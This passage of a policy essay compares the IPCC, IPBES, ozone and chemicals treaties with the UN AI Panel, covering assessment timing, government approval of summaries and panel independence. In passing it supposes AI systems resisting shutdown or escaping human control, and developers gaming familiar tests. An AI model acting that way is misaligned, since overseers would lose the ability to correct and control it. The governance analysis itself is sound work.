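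A review date does not always have this effect. Governments agreed on the sixth assessment's timetable in September 2017, when they already knew the first stocktake would end in 2023. That schedule left more time before the stocktake, and no government had yet seen how a stocktake would use the IPCC's findings. The Dubai decision of 2023, which included IPCC figures for emission cuts and a call to move away from fossil fuels, may have made some governments more cautious.

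Governments can't delay the UN AI Panel in the same way, because the General Assembly has already set an annual deadline and states do not approve the panel's schedule or text, but they could withhold funding or change its mandate at the 2027 review. If one annual report came out late, states could use the previous year's. By contrast, the IPCC's previous volumes on impacts and emissions will be more than six years old when the second stocktake ends.

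### How quickly an AI assessment goes out of date

The IPBES, an intergovernmental body that assesses research on biodiversity, usually takes about three years to produce an assessment. Its reports on the same subject can be much further apart. The first global assessment came out in 2019, and the second is still in progress. The UN AI Panel, by comparison, has to publish every year.

AI capabilities can change substantially within a year. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI cites a study in which the length of certain software tasks that leading systems can complete, measured by how long they take a person, doubled every four to seven months. At that rate, the length would grow by a factor of about three to eight in a year.

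| Time between assessments | Growth if length doubles every seven months | Growth if length doubles every four months |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year (UN AI Panel) | 3.3 times | 8 times |
| 3 years (IPBES) | 35 times | 512 times |
| 6 years (typical for the IPCC) | about 1,250 times | about 262,000 times |

Suppose a system can complete a one-hour task when an assessment comes out. If the length of tasks AI can complete doubles every seven months, its successors could complete tasks of more than three hours after one year, and tasks of about seven months' full-time work after six years. If the length doubles every four months, the six-year figure would be 126 years of full-time work. Projections that far ahead are unreliable, but the calculation shows why an IPCC-style cycle would not suit AI.

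The evidence in an annual report is also older than the report itself. If the cutoff for evidence is three months before publication, the newest evidence will be 15 months old when the next report appears. In that time, task length would grow by a factor of about 4.4 at the slower rate and 13 at the faster one.

The measure covers only certain software tasks, and progress elsewhere may be faster or slower. The evaluation group METR, which publishes the best-known estimates of this kind, usually counts a task as within a system's reach if the system succeeds half the time. That may be enough for a programmer who checks the results, but not for someone running a power station. As systems improve, testers need longer tasks and have to time people doing them, so the most capable systems are the hardest to measure.

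The danger a system poses also does not necessarily rise in proportion to the length of the tasks it can complete. Going from four hours of independent work to eight might make no difference, or it might be just enough for the system to complete a cyberattack without help. An assessor would therefore need to track specific dangerous abilities as well as general progress.

### Evidence that arrives too late

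If governments wait for clear evidence of harm from AI, they may miss the chance to prevent it. The UN AI Panel calls this an "evidence dilemma" or "evidence challenge". One cause is that AI products spread faster than researchers can study them. ChatGPT reached 100 million users in two months, according to the panel, whereas the internet took about 15 years after the arrival of the World Wide Web to reach a billion users. By the time researchers have measured a harm, millions of people and businesses may depend on the product that causes it. For some risks, such as a system escaping human control, the clearest evidence would come only after the disaster had happened.

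Acting early can also be a mistake. Preliminary studies are sometimes wrong, and a rule based on them might ban a useful product or make developers spend money on a safeguard that does not work. The argument for acting before the evidence is clear is strongest when the possible harm is severe and irreversible and governments can easily undo the rule.

The meeting calendar adds to the delay. Suppose researchers discover in June 2027, a month after the second Global Dialogue, that a common safeguard fails on new models. If the panel waits for its next annual report, governments will not discuss the finding at a Dialogue until 2028. By then, the length of tasks that AI systems can complete may have grown another three- to eightfold.

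### Faster science and what it costs

The panel plans to update its main report during the year and to publish thematic briefs on urgent developments. In the example of the failed safeguard, a brief could reach governments within weeks. Because it addresses one question, it can be short, and specialists can check it without reading hundreds of pages. But no meeting is obliged to consider it, so it will help only if officials also have a way to discuss it quickly. The panel's updates to the General Assembly could provide one if governments scheduled them between Dialogues.

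The main drawback of a faster assessment is that it gets less review. Experts comment on the first draft of an IPCC report, experts and governments on the second, and governments on the final one. These three rounds cannot fit into a few weeks. Reviewers with little time or money are likely to drop out first, so the concerns that Kenya and others raised about the IPCC apply even more strongly to a fast AI brief. Such a brief may rely on a few well-funded laboratories and universities, mostly in rich countries.

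Slow review does not guarantee accuracy, however. The IPCC's 2007 assessment wrongly stated that Himalayan glaciers could disappear by 2035. The error remained through every round of review, and the IPCC did not acknowledge it until 2010. An assessor that publishes frequent updates will probably make more mistakes but can correct them sooner.

Assessors could save effort by reviewing each finding only as much as its use requires. A test that every state must adopt needs more checking than a brief that only prompts officials to meet. If the panel marked each finding as preliminary or fully reviewed, negotiators could discuss the preliminary ones at once and write only the reviewed ones into lasting rules. IPCC members have considered something similar. According to The Hindu's *IPCC work on seventh climate assessment threatened by shorter timelines*, a paper drawing on the views of 66 governments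 recommended giving the second stocktake adequate IPCC input, possibly through "a specific dedicated product".

A standing monitoring body would run the same tests on leading models every few months and publish the results, so assessors would not have to wait for researchers to write papers. In climate policy, frequent sources such as the UN Environment Programme's annual report on the gap between countries' emissions and their goals partly make up for the IPCC's slow cycle. The UN AI Panel only reviews existing research, so national AI institutes or a new organization would have to do the testing. Experts would still have to interpret the results and replace tests that were no longer useful, since developers may learn to do well on familiar ones.

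Governments could also act on incomplete evidence by adopting provisional rules. They might, for example, require extra safeguards for a certain type of AI agent for 18 months and ask the panel to assess the evidence before the rule expired. This would limit the harm from a mistake. But if the rule lapsed without a new assessment, states that disliked it could get rid of it by delaying the science, which would repeat the IPCC's problem.

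If the rule instead stayed in force until states had considered an assessment, its opponents would want the report on time. But its supporters might delay it, and a bad rule could last for years. A reasonable compromise would be to extend the rule automatically if the assessment was late, but only once and for a fixed period, such as six months. Neither side could then gain much by delaying the report.

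## Who controls the text of an assessment

A government that expects an unwelcome finding can try to change its wording as well as its publication date. The IPCC lets governments negotiate the wording of its summaries, whereas the members of the UN AI Panel write their text without government involvement. Most proposals for AI fall between these two arrangements.

### Three tests of a useful assessment

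*Knowledge systems for sustainable development* (2003), an influential paper by David Cash and colleagues, proposes that science is more likely to affect decisions if it passes three tests at once. Cash, Clark and colleagues (2002), in *Salience, Credibility, Legitimacy and Boundaries*, had defined the tests in an earlier working paper:

- Credibility: users believe that the information meets scientific standards.
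- Relevance to decisions, or "salience": the information bears on a choice that users face and reaches them in time.
- Legitimacy: users believe that the process was fair and took account of their values and concerns.

Users make all three judgements, so the same report can pass with one government and fail with another. Most officials cannot check a technical finding themselves, so they tend to judge its credibility by who wrote it and how.

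Failing just one test can make an assessment useless. The Global Biodiversity Assessment of the 1990s was a large scientific exercise, but the parties to the biodiversity convention had little interest in the questions it addressed and largely ignored it. In the IPCC's early years, participants from developing countries questioned its fairness because so few of their scientists took part.

A change that improves an assessment on one test can weaken it on another. If ministers help choose the questions, the answers will be more relevant to them, but readers may suspect that politics shaped the findings. Experts who work in isolation avoid this suspicion but may answer questions that no government is asking. Involving more countries makes the process fairer but can widen the subject. Suppose negotiators need to know whether AI agents can resist being shut down. Countries with little computing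 power may reasonably ask for chapters on access to it, and the negotiators would then probably wait longer for a less detailed answer.

One way to reduce the conflict is to involve different people at different stages. In the US National Assessment of climate change, regional groups first helped set the agenda, and a smaller group of experts then did the analysis. The IPCC works similarly, except that governments return at the end.

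### How governments approve an IPCC summary

An IPCC report begins with scoping, in which experts draft an outline and the member governments amend and approve it in plenary. Governments therefore control the topics before anyone writes a finding.

Governments and observer organizations nominate authors of IPCC reports. The IPCC's Bureau, a group of experts elected by governments, chooses among the nominees and tries to balance regions and disciplines. Some Bureau members have also represented their countries in climate negotiations. According to IPCC (2014), the official record of a session in Berlin, outside advisers saw an "inherent conflict of interest" in having governments nominate the Bureau, and recommended fuller disclosure. The IPCC's conflict-of-interest committee thought IPCC leaders should stay out of bodies that negotiate using IPCC findings. Some delegations rejected this,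 partly because developing countries have too few experts to keep the two roles separate.

The authors write their chapters and revise them over three rounds of review. The 2014 report on cutting emissions drew more than 38,000 comments. About fifty people, mostly chapter lead authors, draft the summary for policymakers. O'Reilly and colleagues, who attended twelve author meetings and conducted over 200 interviews during the sixth assessment, found that these drafters commonly censored themselves, often dropping statements that governments had criticized in review. In 2022, for example, they removed a figure on the feasibility of different ways to cut emissions before the approval session started.

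The session usually lasts about a week. Staff project the summary onto a large screen, and delegates can comment on every sentence, footnote and figure. Text under discussion appears in yellow and turns green once nobody objects. If delegates cannot settle a passage quickly, the chair sends it to a smaller "contact group", where interested governments and authors look for a compromise. Every participating government must agree to the final wording.

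The governments accept the much longer underlying report as a whole, without negotiating its text. The authors remain responsible for it, although they may have to adjust it afterwards to make it consistent with the approved summary.

Delegates may not add information to the summary that is not in the underlying report, and the authors can refuse any wording that departs from the evidence. Each sentence therefore needs the consent of both the authors and the governments, which lets governments remove accurate statements but is supposed to prevent them from inserting false ones.

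Tired authors do not always use this power. One told O'Reilly and colleagues that "at 4 am you just say yes", and another regretted letting governments moderate conclusions that the evidence supported. The approval session for the 2022 report on cutting emissions finished more than 40 hours late, and the summary grew by a third as governments added qualifications and footnotes. Only about forty governments took an active part in that cycle's sessions. The last session ended in 2023, 49 hours late, after many delegates from developing countries had gone home.

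Authors can still protect a finding if they hold firm. In February 2022, China objected to a passage on the risks of temporarily exceeding 1.5 °C of warming, arguing that too few studies had examined them. IPCC procedures allow a footnote recording a government's disagreement, but participants regard using one as an embarrassing last resort. After four days in a contact group and a tense plenary, China won several caveats in one paragraph. But the finding that exceeding 1.5 °C, even temporarily, would bring severe additional risks stayed in the section's main statement.

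### The Berlin meeting of 2014

The meeting that approved the fifth assessment's summary on cutting emissions is the best test of whether treaty bargaining affects the science. Representatives of 107 governments met in Berlin in April 2014, twenty months before the deadline for what became the Paris Agreement. The UNFCCC had given developed countries heavier duties than developing ones, and governments were arguing over whether the new treaty should keep that division.

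The draft summary sorted countries into the World Bank's four income groups and showed how each group's emissions had changed since 1970. In the most recent decade, emissions had started to level off in industrialized countries but had grown rapidly in upper-middle-income countries, including China and Brazil.

The authors defended the income groups on scientific grounds, according to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 7–12 April 2014* (2014). They said that researchers often used such groups, that income explained emissions better than any other indicator they had assessed, and that four groups kept similar countries together. Sorting countries only into developed and developing would have hidden how little the poorest ones emitted.

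Many developing countries, including China, India, Brazil, Saudi Arabia and Malaysia, objected to both the method and its likely use. Raman's *Contentious issues at the Berlin climate change meeting* sets out their case. The assessment kept each country in the same income group for the whole period from 1970 to 2010, even if its income had changed greatly. A country that was poor in 1970 and had industrialized by 2010 thus counted as upper-middle-income throughout. This tends to put fast-growing countries in one group and makes that group's emissions appear to rise more steeply. The objection has some merit, but moving countries between groups would have created a different distortion. If China had changed groups, one group's total would have fallen sharply and another's would have jumped, even if China's emissions had stayed the same.

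Sweden proposed a footnote to reassure the objectors. The authors then offered to remove the word "income" from almost the whole section and use four very similar groups under another name. The objectors accepted neither idea. On Friday evening Ottmar Edenhofer, a co-chair of the working group, proposed deleting the disputed figures, and the governments agreed.

The negotiators cut three figures or parts of figures that used income groups from the summary, and another that showed emissions by region. They could not agree on replacement text either, so they also deleted most of the discussion of how emissions differed between groups of countries. Several objectors then insisted on removing two references to the relevant chapters. All of this material stayed in the underlying report and its Technical Summary, a longer digest that governments do not negotiate. Thirteen delegations recorded reservations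 about it. At the next session, in Copenhagen, Saudi Arabia asked speakers presenting the Technical Summary to mention those reservations, according to the IPCC.

At the meeting, governments approved a sentence identifying economic and population growth as the most important drivers of rising emissions worldwide. The material they removed was mainly about which countries the increase had come from. The Earth Negotiations Bulletin therefore slightly overstated the loss when it described the finding that income had driven the increase as the "clearest casualty" of the meeting.

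The deletions also removed a reference to consumption-based emissions that could have helped some of the objectors. Consumption-based accounts assign the emissions from making a television to the country where someone buys it, so they usually raise the totals of rich importing countries.

### How far the treaty talks affected the science

Both sides in Berlin had the treaty in mind. The objectors said openly that negotiators would use the summary's income groups in the UNFCCC talks. Raman reports that some developed countries called the data the "weapon" they needed there. Raman works for the Third World Network, which sympathized with the objectors, so this account should be read with some caution. But the dispute is hard to explain without the treaty, because few ministers would spend a week arguing about World Bank categories that had no bearing on the talks.

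Rich countries bargained over the text too. The draft called the UNFCCC the central forum for dealing with climate change. China, Brazil and others wanted "primary" instead, but the United States refused. After a 45-minute plenary debate and further talks in a contact group, governments settled on "the main multilateral forum". They also cut the section on international cooperation from two pages to half a page. More generally, governments' preferences about the wording of IPCC summaries tend to follow their preferences about climate policy.

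Treaty bargaining affected the summary only where the text suggested who should act. The Earth Negotiations Bulletin found the Berlin discussions more political than those on the physical science and on the impacts of climate change. The governments did not rewrite the chapters, and the estimates of total global emissions stayed in the summary.

The same problem returned in 2022, when a draft figure compared the money going into cutting emissions with the money needed, showing developed and developing countries separately. The United States objected to separating them, and China vetoed a version that didn't. O'Reilly and colleagues report that the co-chair removed the figure and regretted losing it "because of four words". The words "developed" and "developing" remained elsewhere in the summary, where nobody had to specify which countries they meant.

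It is hard to say how much the formal links between the IPCC and the UNFCCC contributed to these disputes, because negotiators can use an IPCC chart as an argument without any such link. But governments would probably fight harder over a sentence that automatically required them to restrict an AI model than they do over a chart that binds nobody. An AI assessment would be most exposed to this pressure if it compared countries, for example by showing which countries' developers had the weakest safeguards.

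### What the participants published

Robert Stavins, a Harvard economist and one of the report's lead authors, asked within days of the Berlin meeting whether the approval process was broken. *IPCC authors discuss how science meets politics* (Pidcock, 2014) quotes his complaint that governments had treated any text that conflicted with their negotiating positions as unacceptable. He did not accuse them of changing the main report's conclusions.

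That July, David Victor and two co-authors continued the argument in the journal *Science*, writing that a few countries could block findings that many scientists had agreed were robust. But Victor stressed that the full report was unchanged, and he thought the IPCC's conclusions could not be entirely separated from policy.

Dubash, Fleurbaey and Kartha (2014), who helped write the report, defended government approval in *Political implications of data presentation*. They argued that approval gives governments a sense of ownership that an ordinary technical report cannot, and that more insulation from governments would probably make the summary less relevant. According to National Geographic (2014), they wanted scientists and policymakers to talk more and earlier while preparing future reports. This might have helped in Berlin, because governments had objected to income groups at another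 IPCC meeting only weeks before.

Edenhofer wrote that the approved summary was still scientifically credible because the authors had kept it consistent with the underlying report. In the Potsdam Institute's *IPCC Co-Chair calls for re-thinking of policy assessments*, he said the difficulty came mainly from facts and values being entangled, and less from the IPCC's procedures. He said the IPCC would have to find a way to assess climate policies in summaries that governments approve, or risk becoming less relevant.

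The philosopher John Broome, another author, was more sceptical of the short summary. In The Philosophers' Magazine (2014), he recommended the Technical Summary as fuller and more reliable.

These accounts disagree more about how much the episode mattered than about what happened. Nobody showed that the governments had put a false statement in the summary, so the damage to its accuracy was small. But the summary became less relevant to governments' upcoming decision about how to divide the work of cutting emissions. Two years later Stavins and Edenhofer co-wrote a paper that discussed the IPCC's difficulties, but they and their co-authors still believed it was an important channel between researchers and policymakers (Chan, Carraro and colleagues, 2016).

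### Approved in October, disputed in December

If approval gives governments ownership of the findings, they should find them hard to reject later. Buck, Al Khourdajie and colleagues (2025) write in *Four scenarios for an IPCC navigating Artificial Intelligence* that governments do not usually question an approved summary in the UNFCCC talks. The best-known exception is the special report on 1.5 °C, which the climate conference had itself requested.

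IPCC members approved the report's summary in Incheon, South Korea, in October 2018. Two months later, at the climate conference in Katowice, the treaty's scientific body discussed how to respond. Small island states and most other parties wanted to "welcome" the report. The United States, Saudi Arabia, Russia and Kuwait would agree only to "note" it. Because decisions required consensus, these four countries were able to block any agreed text, and the chair had to postpone the matter to the next session.

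The US government said that welcoming the report would mean endorsing it. It had already said in Incheon that accepting the report did not mean endorsing its specific findings. In its view, approving the summary meant only agreeing that it fairly described what the scientists had concluded. This position was consistent, though unhelpful, because a government can agree that a summary is accurate and still refuse to base policy on it.

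A week later, the conference avoided the dispute by welcoming the "timely completion" of the report in its final decision. The decision also thanked the IPCC and invited countries to use the information. In June 2019 the scientific body agreed on a short text and closed the item.

The refusal embarrassed the conference but had little practical effect. Governments, courts and campaigners went on using the report, and later climate conferences put more emphasis on the 1.5 °C limit. Even so, governments that want a shared basis for an AI safety agreement cannot assume that approving a summary will provide one. As parties to the agreement, they would also need to decide together what they will do with the findings.

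### Two reports for AI

Pouget and colleagues, writing for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace in 2024, concluded that no single AI report could satisfy every demand on it, and recommended two. The UN would produce a broad report on AI's risks and benefits every few years, with governments deeply involved, as in the IPCC. Independent scientists would write an annual report on the risks of the most advanced systems. Governments would gain ownership through the first report, while the second could be quick and technical.

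Three possible hosts were considered for the independent report: the network of national AI safety institutes, the OECD and the International Science Council. The institutes had an uncertain future, the OECD was somewhat exclusive, and the council had weaker funding. The two teams could share advisers or attend each other's meetings, but working too closely together might slow the independent report or compromise it.

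The UN did not follow this advice, so governments now have two fairly quick reports by independent experts and no text of their own.

The negotiated report would be too slow to keep up with AI capabilities, but it might work for slower-moving subjects, such as definitions or the effects of AI on employment. Governments could also quote whichever report suited them, though this would be a problem mainly if the reports contradicted each other on facts. The teams could reduce this problem by explaining any differences. Pouget and colleagues acknowledge that the IPCC model may be too ambitious, because similar bodies have failed to gain the same influence and the IPCC has become more politicized.

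### A council that could amend by vote

Morse, Trager and Lall (2025), in *AIGI Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI*, proposed a council of 40 states to give governments a role without giving each of them a veto. The UN General Assembly would elect the council's members for three-year terms. The council would approve the choice of experts and the final annual report, but could change the experts' text only by a two-thirds vote. Any member could add a footnote of dissent without a vote.

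If all 40 states voted, an amendment would need 27 votes. In Berlin, any government could block the text, so the objectors could get the income groups removed by refusing to agree. Under this proposal, the income groups would have stayed unless the objectors persuaded most of the council, and footnotes would have recorded their objections. The International AI Safety Report has used a similar way of recording objections. Ireland's representative on its advisory panel recorded a concern that the tone of the 2024 interim version was "excessively negative", and the authors did not have to change their findings.

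However, the proposal also lets the council overrule the experts if enough states agree. IPCC authors are protected from this because they can refuse wording that contradicts the evidence. The main bloc of developing countries has 134 members, about 69 per cent of the UN. If the council had the same proportions, the bloc would hold about 28 of the 40 seats, just enough to amend any sentence. Its members often disagree, so this would not happen routinely, but a vote is a poor way to decide whether an AI safeguard works.

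Letting the experts reject amendments that depart from the evidence would be a simple correction. Governments could still change the emphasis or ask for a clearer explanation. The council must also approve the final report by a two-thirds vote, so 14 states voting together could withhold approval. Publishing the report on a fixed date, with or without the council's approval, would prevent them from delaying the findings.

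Morse and colleagues also recommended a norm that countries with the most advanced AI should sit on the council. But the United States voted against the panel's appointment and might refuse a seat. Without the United States, the council would have less political weight, and the government best able to act on the report would play no part in approving it.

### Rules the UN AI Panel must write for itself

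The UN chose neither approval by consensus nor a council, so much depends on how the panel organizes its own work. Tony Oweke, who took part in the negotiations, writes in the Council on Foreign Relations article that developing countries wanted a limited channel for states to guide the panel's administration, while richer countries strongly opposed any such influence. The governments could not agree on detailed principles, so they adopted a vague resolution that left the question open.

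Governments set the IPCC's rules for preparing reports, settling disagreements and handling conflicts of interest. The UN AI Panel's Co-Chairs and Vice-Chairs have to write and apply comparable rules themselves. The panel's 40 members meet mainly online, and most are unfamiliar with UN procedure. Oweke sees setting its own rules as a burden for the panel but also an opportunity, because it can choose methods that suit a fast-moving subject.

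A government that dislikes a finding can attack a missing or unclear rule more easily than the evidence. The panel could make this harder by publishing its rules before it drafts the next report and not changing them until the report is finished. Governments could comment publicly on the rules without gaining control over the report's text. Some states would consider these rules less legitimate than ones they had adopted themselves, but this approach would avoid reopening the dispute that produced the vague resolution.

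### Doubts about donors and firms

An assessment can be independent of governments and still depend on donors or companies. Oweke notes that four of the panel's 40 members have their main jobs at large American technology firms. They bring knowledge that few outsiders have, but their employers could gain or lose from the findings.

Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) raised further doubts in *UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence*, a week after the panel published its first report. The panel had named its funders as Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, a private fund whose money comes from the technology sector. It had not disclosed how much each gave or on what conditions, nor published its members' declarations of interest. Tucker and colleagues argue that outsiders therefore cannot check whether anyone has captured the panel,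 but they say explicitly that the missing information is not evidence that anyone has.

The resolution already requires members to disclose their conflicts of interest, but disclosure to the UN does not help the public. The European Medicines Agency publishes its experts' declarations in a searchable database, while the IPCC keeps individual disclosures confidential and has a committee review them. Tucker and colleagues recommend full publication and a standing committee that can exclude members from work in which they have an interest. They also want donors to pay into a common pool, so that no government's money supports a particular product.

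The critics' objection to the panel's evidence is harder to answer. The panel warned that developers carry out many of the safety assessments of their own systems, yet its claims about what AI can do relied heavily on evidence from developers and organizations close to them. It had little choice, because companies control so much of the data. But it could still mark which findings depend on a company's own tests and which ones outsiders have reproduced.

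Tucker and colleagues ask whether states can filter the panel's text, as they do in the IPCC. The resolution gives states no such power, so on this point the panel is more independent than its critics suggest. States could still pressure it through appointments and funding.

The choice of topics has drawn different criticisms. Tucker and colleagues think the report gave too much space to catastrophic risks from the most advanced systems, a research interest of some prominent members, and too little to harms from existing products. McNeil (2026), in *UN Scientific Panel Warns of AI Concentration, But UN's Vision Entrenches It*, objects that the report promotes the spread of AI even though this could make countries more dependent on a few companies. McNeil argues that deciding what counts as a risk or an opportunity is already a political choice. No procedure can remove that choice, but the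 panel could publish its reasons for including or omitting topics, and report how many members disagreed with a major finding and why.

### The objection to any IPCC for AI

The Competitive Enterprise Institute, an American think tank that campaigns against regulation, opposes creating an IPCC for AI. Its response to the Bletchley summit, *Creating An IPCC For AI Would Be A Historic Mistake*, repeats several criticisms of the IPCC: that its reports exaggerate risks, that scientists feel pressure to conform, and that governments fill author teams with people who share their views. It adds that a similar body for AI could eventually gain the power to approve advanced models before companies release them.

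The record of government approval barely supports the charge of exaggeration. In the disputes over income groups, overshoot and the 1.5 °C report, the objecting governments wanted to remove or weaken findings. Pouget and colleagues mention the opposite accusation, that political compromise has made the IPCC too optimistic about the effects of climate change. The two accusations do not disprove each other, but together they make a consistent bias towards alarm less likely.

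Pressure to conform is a more serious concern, because any group that aims for consensus may discourage dissent. Governments also influence who writes, through nominations to the IPCC and appointments to the UN AI Panel. That panel's limit of two members per nationality prevents one government from filling it with its own citizens, but would not stop several governments from favouring experts with similar opinions. Published selection criteria and signed minority statements would help with both problems.

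Neither of the existing AI assessments has the licensing power that opponents fear. The UN AI Panel is not allowed to prescribe policy, let alone decide which products a company can sell. States could later write its findings into a licensing system, but they would have to negotiate that system separately, and opponents could oppose it in those negotiations without giving up the assessment.

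## Treaties in which a scientific finding leads to a decision

Several treaties link scientific findings to government decisions, though none lets scientists change the rules by themselves. Under the treaties on ozone, toxic chemicals and whaling, experts report their findings and governments then decide, if necessary by vote. Governments have adopted many new controls this way under the ozone and chemicals treaties, but the whaling commission stopped following its scientists' advice on commercial quotas in the 1990s.

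### An ozone treaty based on a prediction

The ozone layer, high in the atmosphere, absorbs ultraviolet light that can damage DNA. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland concluded that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases used in refrigerators, foams and spray cans, would drift up to this layer and release chlorine. Other researchers thought chlorine could destroy ozone.

Ozone depletion was still largely a theory when governments signed the Montreal Protocol in September 1987. Benedick (2005), the chief American negotiator, recalls in *The Case of the Montreal Protocol* that thirty years of measurements had shown no statistically meaningful loss of ozone over the middle latitudes. Models predicted no global loss for at least another twenty years if emissions stayed at existing levels. British scientists had reported a deep seasonal "hole" over Antarctica in 1985, but most scientists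 considered it an anomaly because it did not fit the models.

The treaty covered only eight chemicals: five CFCs and three halons, which are used in fire extinguishers. Developed countries had to freeze their CFC consumption at the 1986 level from mid-1989, then cut it to 80 per cent of that level from July 1993 and 50 per cent from July 1998. Under the original text of UNEP's *Article 2*, the last cut applied automatically unless two-thirds of the parties, accounting for at least two-thirds of total consumption, voted otherwise in light of the scientific assessments. Scientific uncertainty alone could not delay the cut, because opponents had to win a vote to stop it.

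### Regular assessments and adjustable limits

UNEP's *Article 6* requires the parties to assess the treaty's controls at least every four years, beginning in 1990. At least a year before each assessment, they convene expert panels and decide their members and topics. The first round had four panels, but two later merged, leaving one on the ozone layer, one on the effects of ozone loss, and one on technology and economics. The three panels have completed nine full assessments since 1991, according to UNEP, and the tenth is due at the end of 2026.

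The parties can use the assessments to "adjust" the limits on any chemical the treaty already covers. Under the current version of UNEP's *Article 2*, they must receive a proposal at least six months before the meeting that considers it. If they try and fail to reach consensus, they can adopt the adjustment by a two-thirds majority that includes most of the developing countries voting and most of the other countries voting. The decision binds every party, including those that voted against it, and normally takes effect six months after the official notification. No parliament has to ratify it. In practice the parties have adopted adjustments by consensus, but a state that threatens to block one knows that the others could outvote it.

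The original rule favoured large consumers, because the two-thirds majority had to represent at least half of total consumption. North America, Europe and Japan then accounted for about 80 per cent of it. In the London Amendment (UNEP's *Annex II*, 1990), governments replaced this rule with the double majority and created a fund to cover developing countries' extra costs. Developing countries could also delay each control by ten years.

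To add a new chemical, governments need an amendment, which binds only the states that ratify it. They used both procedures in London in June 1990. The adjustments entered into force on 7 March 1991 (Marine Mammal Commission, *Adjustments to the Montreal Protocol on Substances That Deplete the Ozone Layer*, 1990), but the amendment did not take effect until August 1992. Even so, the list has grown from eight chemicals to more than 90.

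The parties can also adjust the treaty's "ozone depleting potentials", which compare the damage a tonne of each chemical does. In 1995 they lowered the figure for the pesticide methyl bromide from 0.7 to 0.6 (UNEP, *Adjustments agreed at the Seventh Meeting of the Parties*). This is a reference link like the one for methane in the climate treaties, except that the ozone parties can update their figures by vote.

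### How the limit on CFCs fell to zero

CFC-12, once the usual refrigerant in car air conditioners, shows how the procedure works. The treaty limits CFC-12 and the four other original CFCs as a group.

In March 1988, six months after the signing, an international review, the Ozone Trends Panel, reported that ozone over heavily populated parts of the northern hemisphere had declined since 1969. UNEP's *Draft Synthesis Report* (1989), which drew on the work of the treaty's own panels, put the winter loss at 3 to 5 per cent and could not attribute it to any known natural process. It also warned that atmospheric chlorine, then about 3 parts per billion, would at least double during the next century even if every country obeyed the treaty. The Antarctic hole had begun to form at only 1.5 to 2 parts per billion, so halving CFC consumption would not close it. The technology panel reported that countries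 could cut the five CFCs by 95 to 98 per cent by 2000.

Governments agreed in London to end consumption in developed countries by 2000 (UNEP, *Annex I*, 1990). The next scientific assessment, in 1991, found that ozone was also declining in spring and summer. In Copenhagen in November 1992, governments moved the deadline up to 1996, with exceptions for essential uses (UNEP, *Annex I*, 1992). India Environment Portal's *Anxiety helps hasten ozone safety deadlines* attributes the earlier date to reports that ozone loss was accelerating.

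The table shows the limits for developed countries as a percentage of their 1986 consumption.

| Year | Original text, 1987 | London, 1990 | Copenhagen, 1992 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1994 | 80% | 100% | 25% |
| 1995 | 80% | 50% | 25% |
| 1996 | 80% | 50% | 0% |
| 1997 | 80% | 15% | 0% |
| 2000 | 50% | 0% | 0% |

The London schedule was looser than the original text at first, because it dropped the 20 per cent cut due in 1993, but much stricter overall. A country that consumed 100,000 tonnes in 1986 could have consumed a total of 525,000 tonnes from 1993 to 1999 under the original text, 345,000 under the London schedule and 150,000 under the Copenhagen schedule.

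### Ozone science or substitutes

Edward Parson, who studies environmental policy, argues that the Montreal Protocol succeeded largely because experts assessed the substitutes for CFCs. In *The Technology Assessment Approach to Climate Change* (Issues in Science and Technology), he contrasts the treaty's technology panel with two American studies from 1979. The Rand Corporation concluded that the United States could cut CFC use by at most 25 per cent at any price, and the National Academy of Sciences put the maximum at 50 per cent. Advocates of deeper cuts lacked the technical knowledge to challenge the industry's claims.

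By the time the technology panel started work, the 1987 treaty had committed governments to a 50 per cent cut in CFCs. Companies that used CFCs, such as electronics manufacturers, needed alternatives quickly and were willing to send their best engineers. The panel divided the engineers into groups by use, including refrigeration, foams and solvents. A group could solve problems that even a large company could not solve alone, so the assessment helped make deeper cuts possible. The panel repeatedly reported that countries could move faster than people had believed, and its estimates were usually right or slightly too cautious.

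To limit bias, the organizers brought together people with overlapping knowledge and conflicting interests. A supplier of one substitute would challenge exaggerated claims about another, and companies that had to pay for the change would object to an unrealistic pace. The organizers excluded CFC producers until 1990 because negotiators distrusted them. From the start, the ozone treaty's technology panel had to manage conflicts of interest while using companies' expertise, a problem that Velasco and colleagues suggest earlier panels have not fully confronted.

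Benedick gives more credit to atmospheric science, which he calls the driving force behind ozone policy. Grundmann (2018) disagrees in *Ozone and climate governance*, noting that the Ozone Trends Panel agreed that ozone was declining but not on the cause. The United States had also banned most CFC spray cans in the 1970s, so American producers had a commercial reason to want the same rules for their European rivals. This helps explain American support for the treaty in 1987, but it explains less well why governments went from a 50 per cent cut to a full phase-out within three years, soon after scientists had measured the damage.

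The decisions suggest that both kinds of assessment mattered. The scientists' findings implied that CFCs had to be eliminated, but not by when, and governments chose the year by which the technology panel thought an almost complete phase-out was feasible. On halons, governments went further than the panel advised. The panel had found no equivalent substitutes and thought cuts of 50 to 60 per cent were possible by 1997, but in Copenhagen governments set the limit at zero from 1994, except for essential uses. Delegates were still discussing the use of one halon in civil aircraft in July 2026, according to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 13–17 July 2026* (2026). The treaty limits only new supplies, so airlines can keep using recycled stocks.

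In Parson's account, when companies believed they could block further controls, they did not take the panel's work seriously and its reports were weak. If governments ask AI developers to assess their own safeguards before committing to any limits, the result might be weak reports like the studies of 1979.

### Listing toxic chemicals under the Stockholm Convention

The Stockholm Convention of 2001 deals with toxic chemicals that last for years, build up in living things and travel long distances. It started with twelve and now covers more than thirty. Its parties appoint a review committee of 31 experts, whom governments nominate, and any party can propose a chemical. The procedure has six steps:

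1. Screening: the committee checks the proposal against set criteria. For example, a chemical counts as persistent if half of it remains in water after two months.
2. Risk profile: the committee decides whether the chemical's spread is likely to cause enough harm to warrant global action. A lack of full scientific certainty cannot stop the proposal.
3. Risk management evaluation: the committee studies the chemical's uses, the substitutes and the costs of controlling it.
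4. Recommendation: the committee advises the conference of the parties whether to ban or restrict the chemical.
5. Decision: the conference tries to reach consensus, but can list the chemical by a three-quarters majority.
6. Opt-out: a party has one year to reject the new listing. Some parties, including India, declared when they joined that new listings would bind them only if they ratified them.

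The committee cannot block a chemical permanently. If the committee rejects a proposal twice during the scientific stages, the party that made it can ask the conference to let the proposal proceed.

UV-328, which protects plastics and coatings from sunlight, went through the procedure fairly quickly. Switzerland proposed it in May 2020. The committee found in January 2021 that it met the screening criteria, adopted the risk profile a year later and recommended a ban in September 2022. Governments listed it in May 2023, and the listing took effect for most parties in February 2025.

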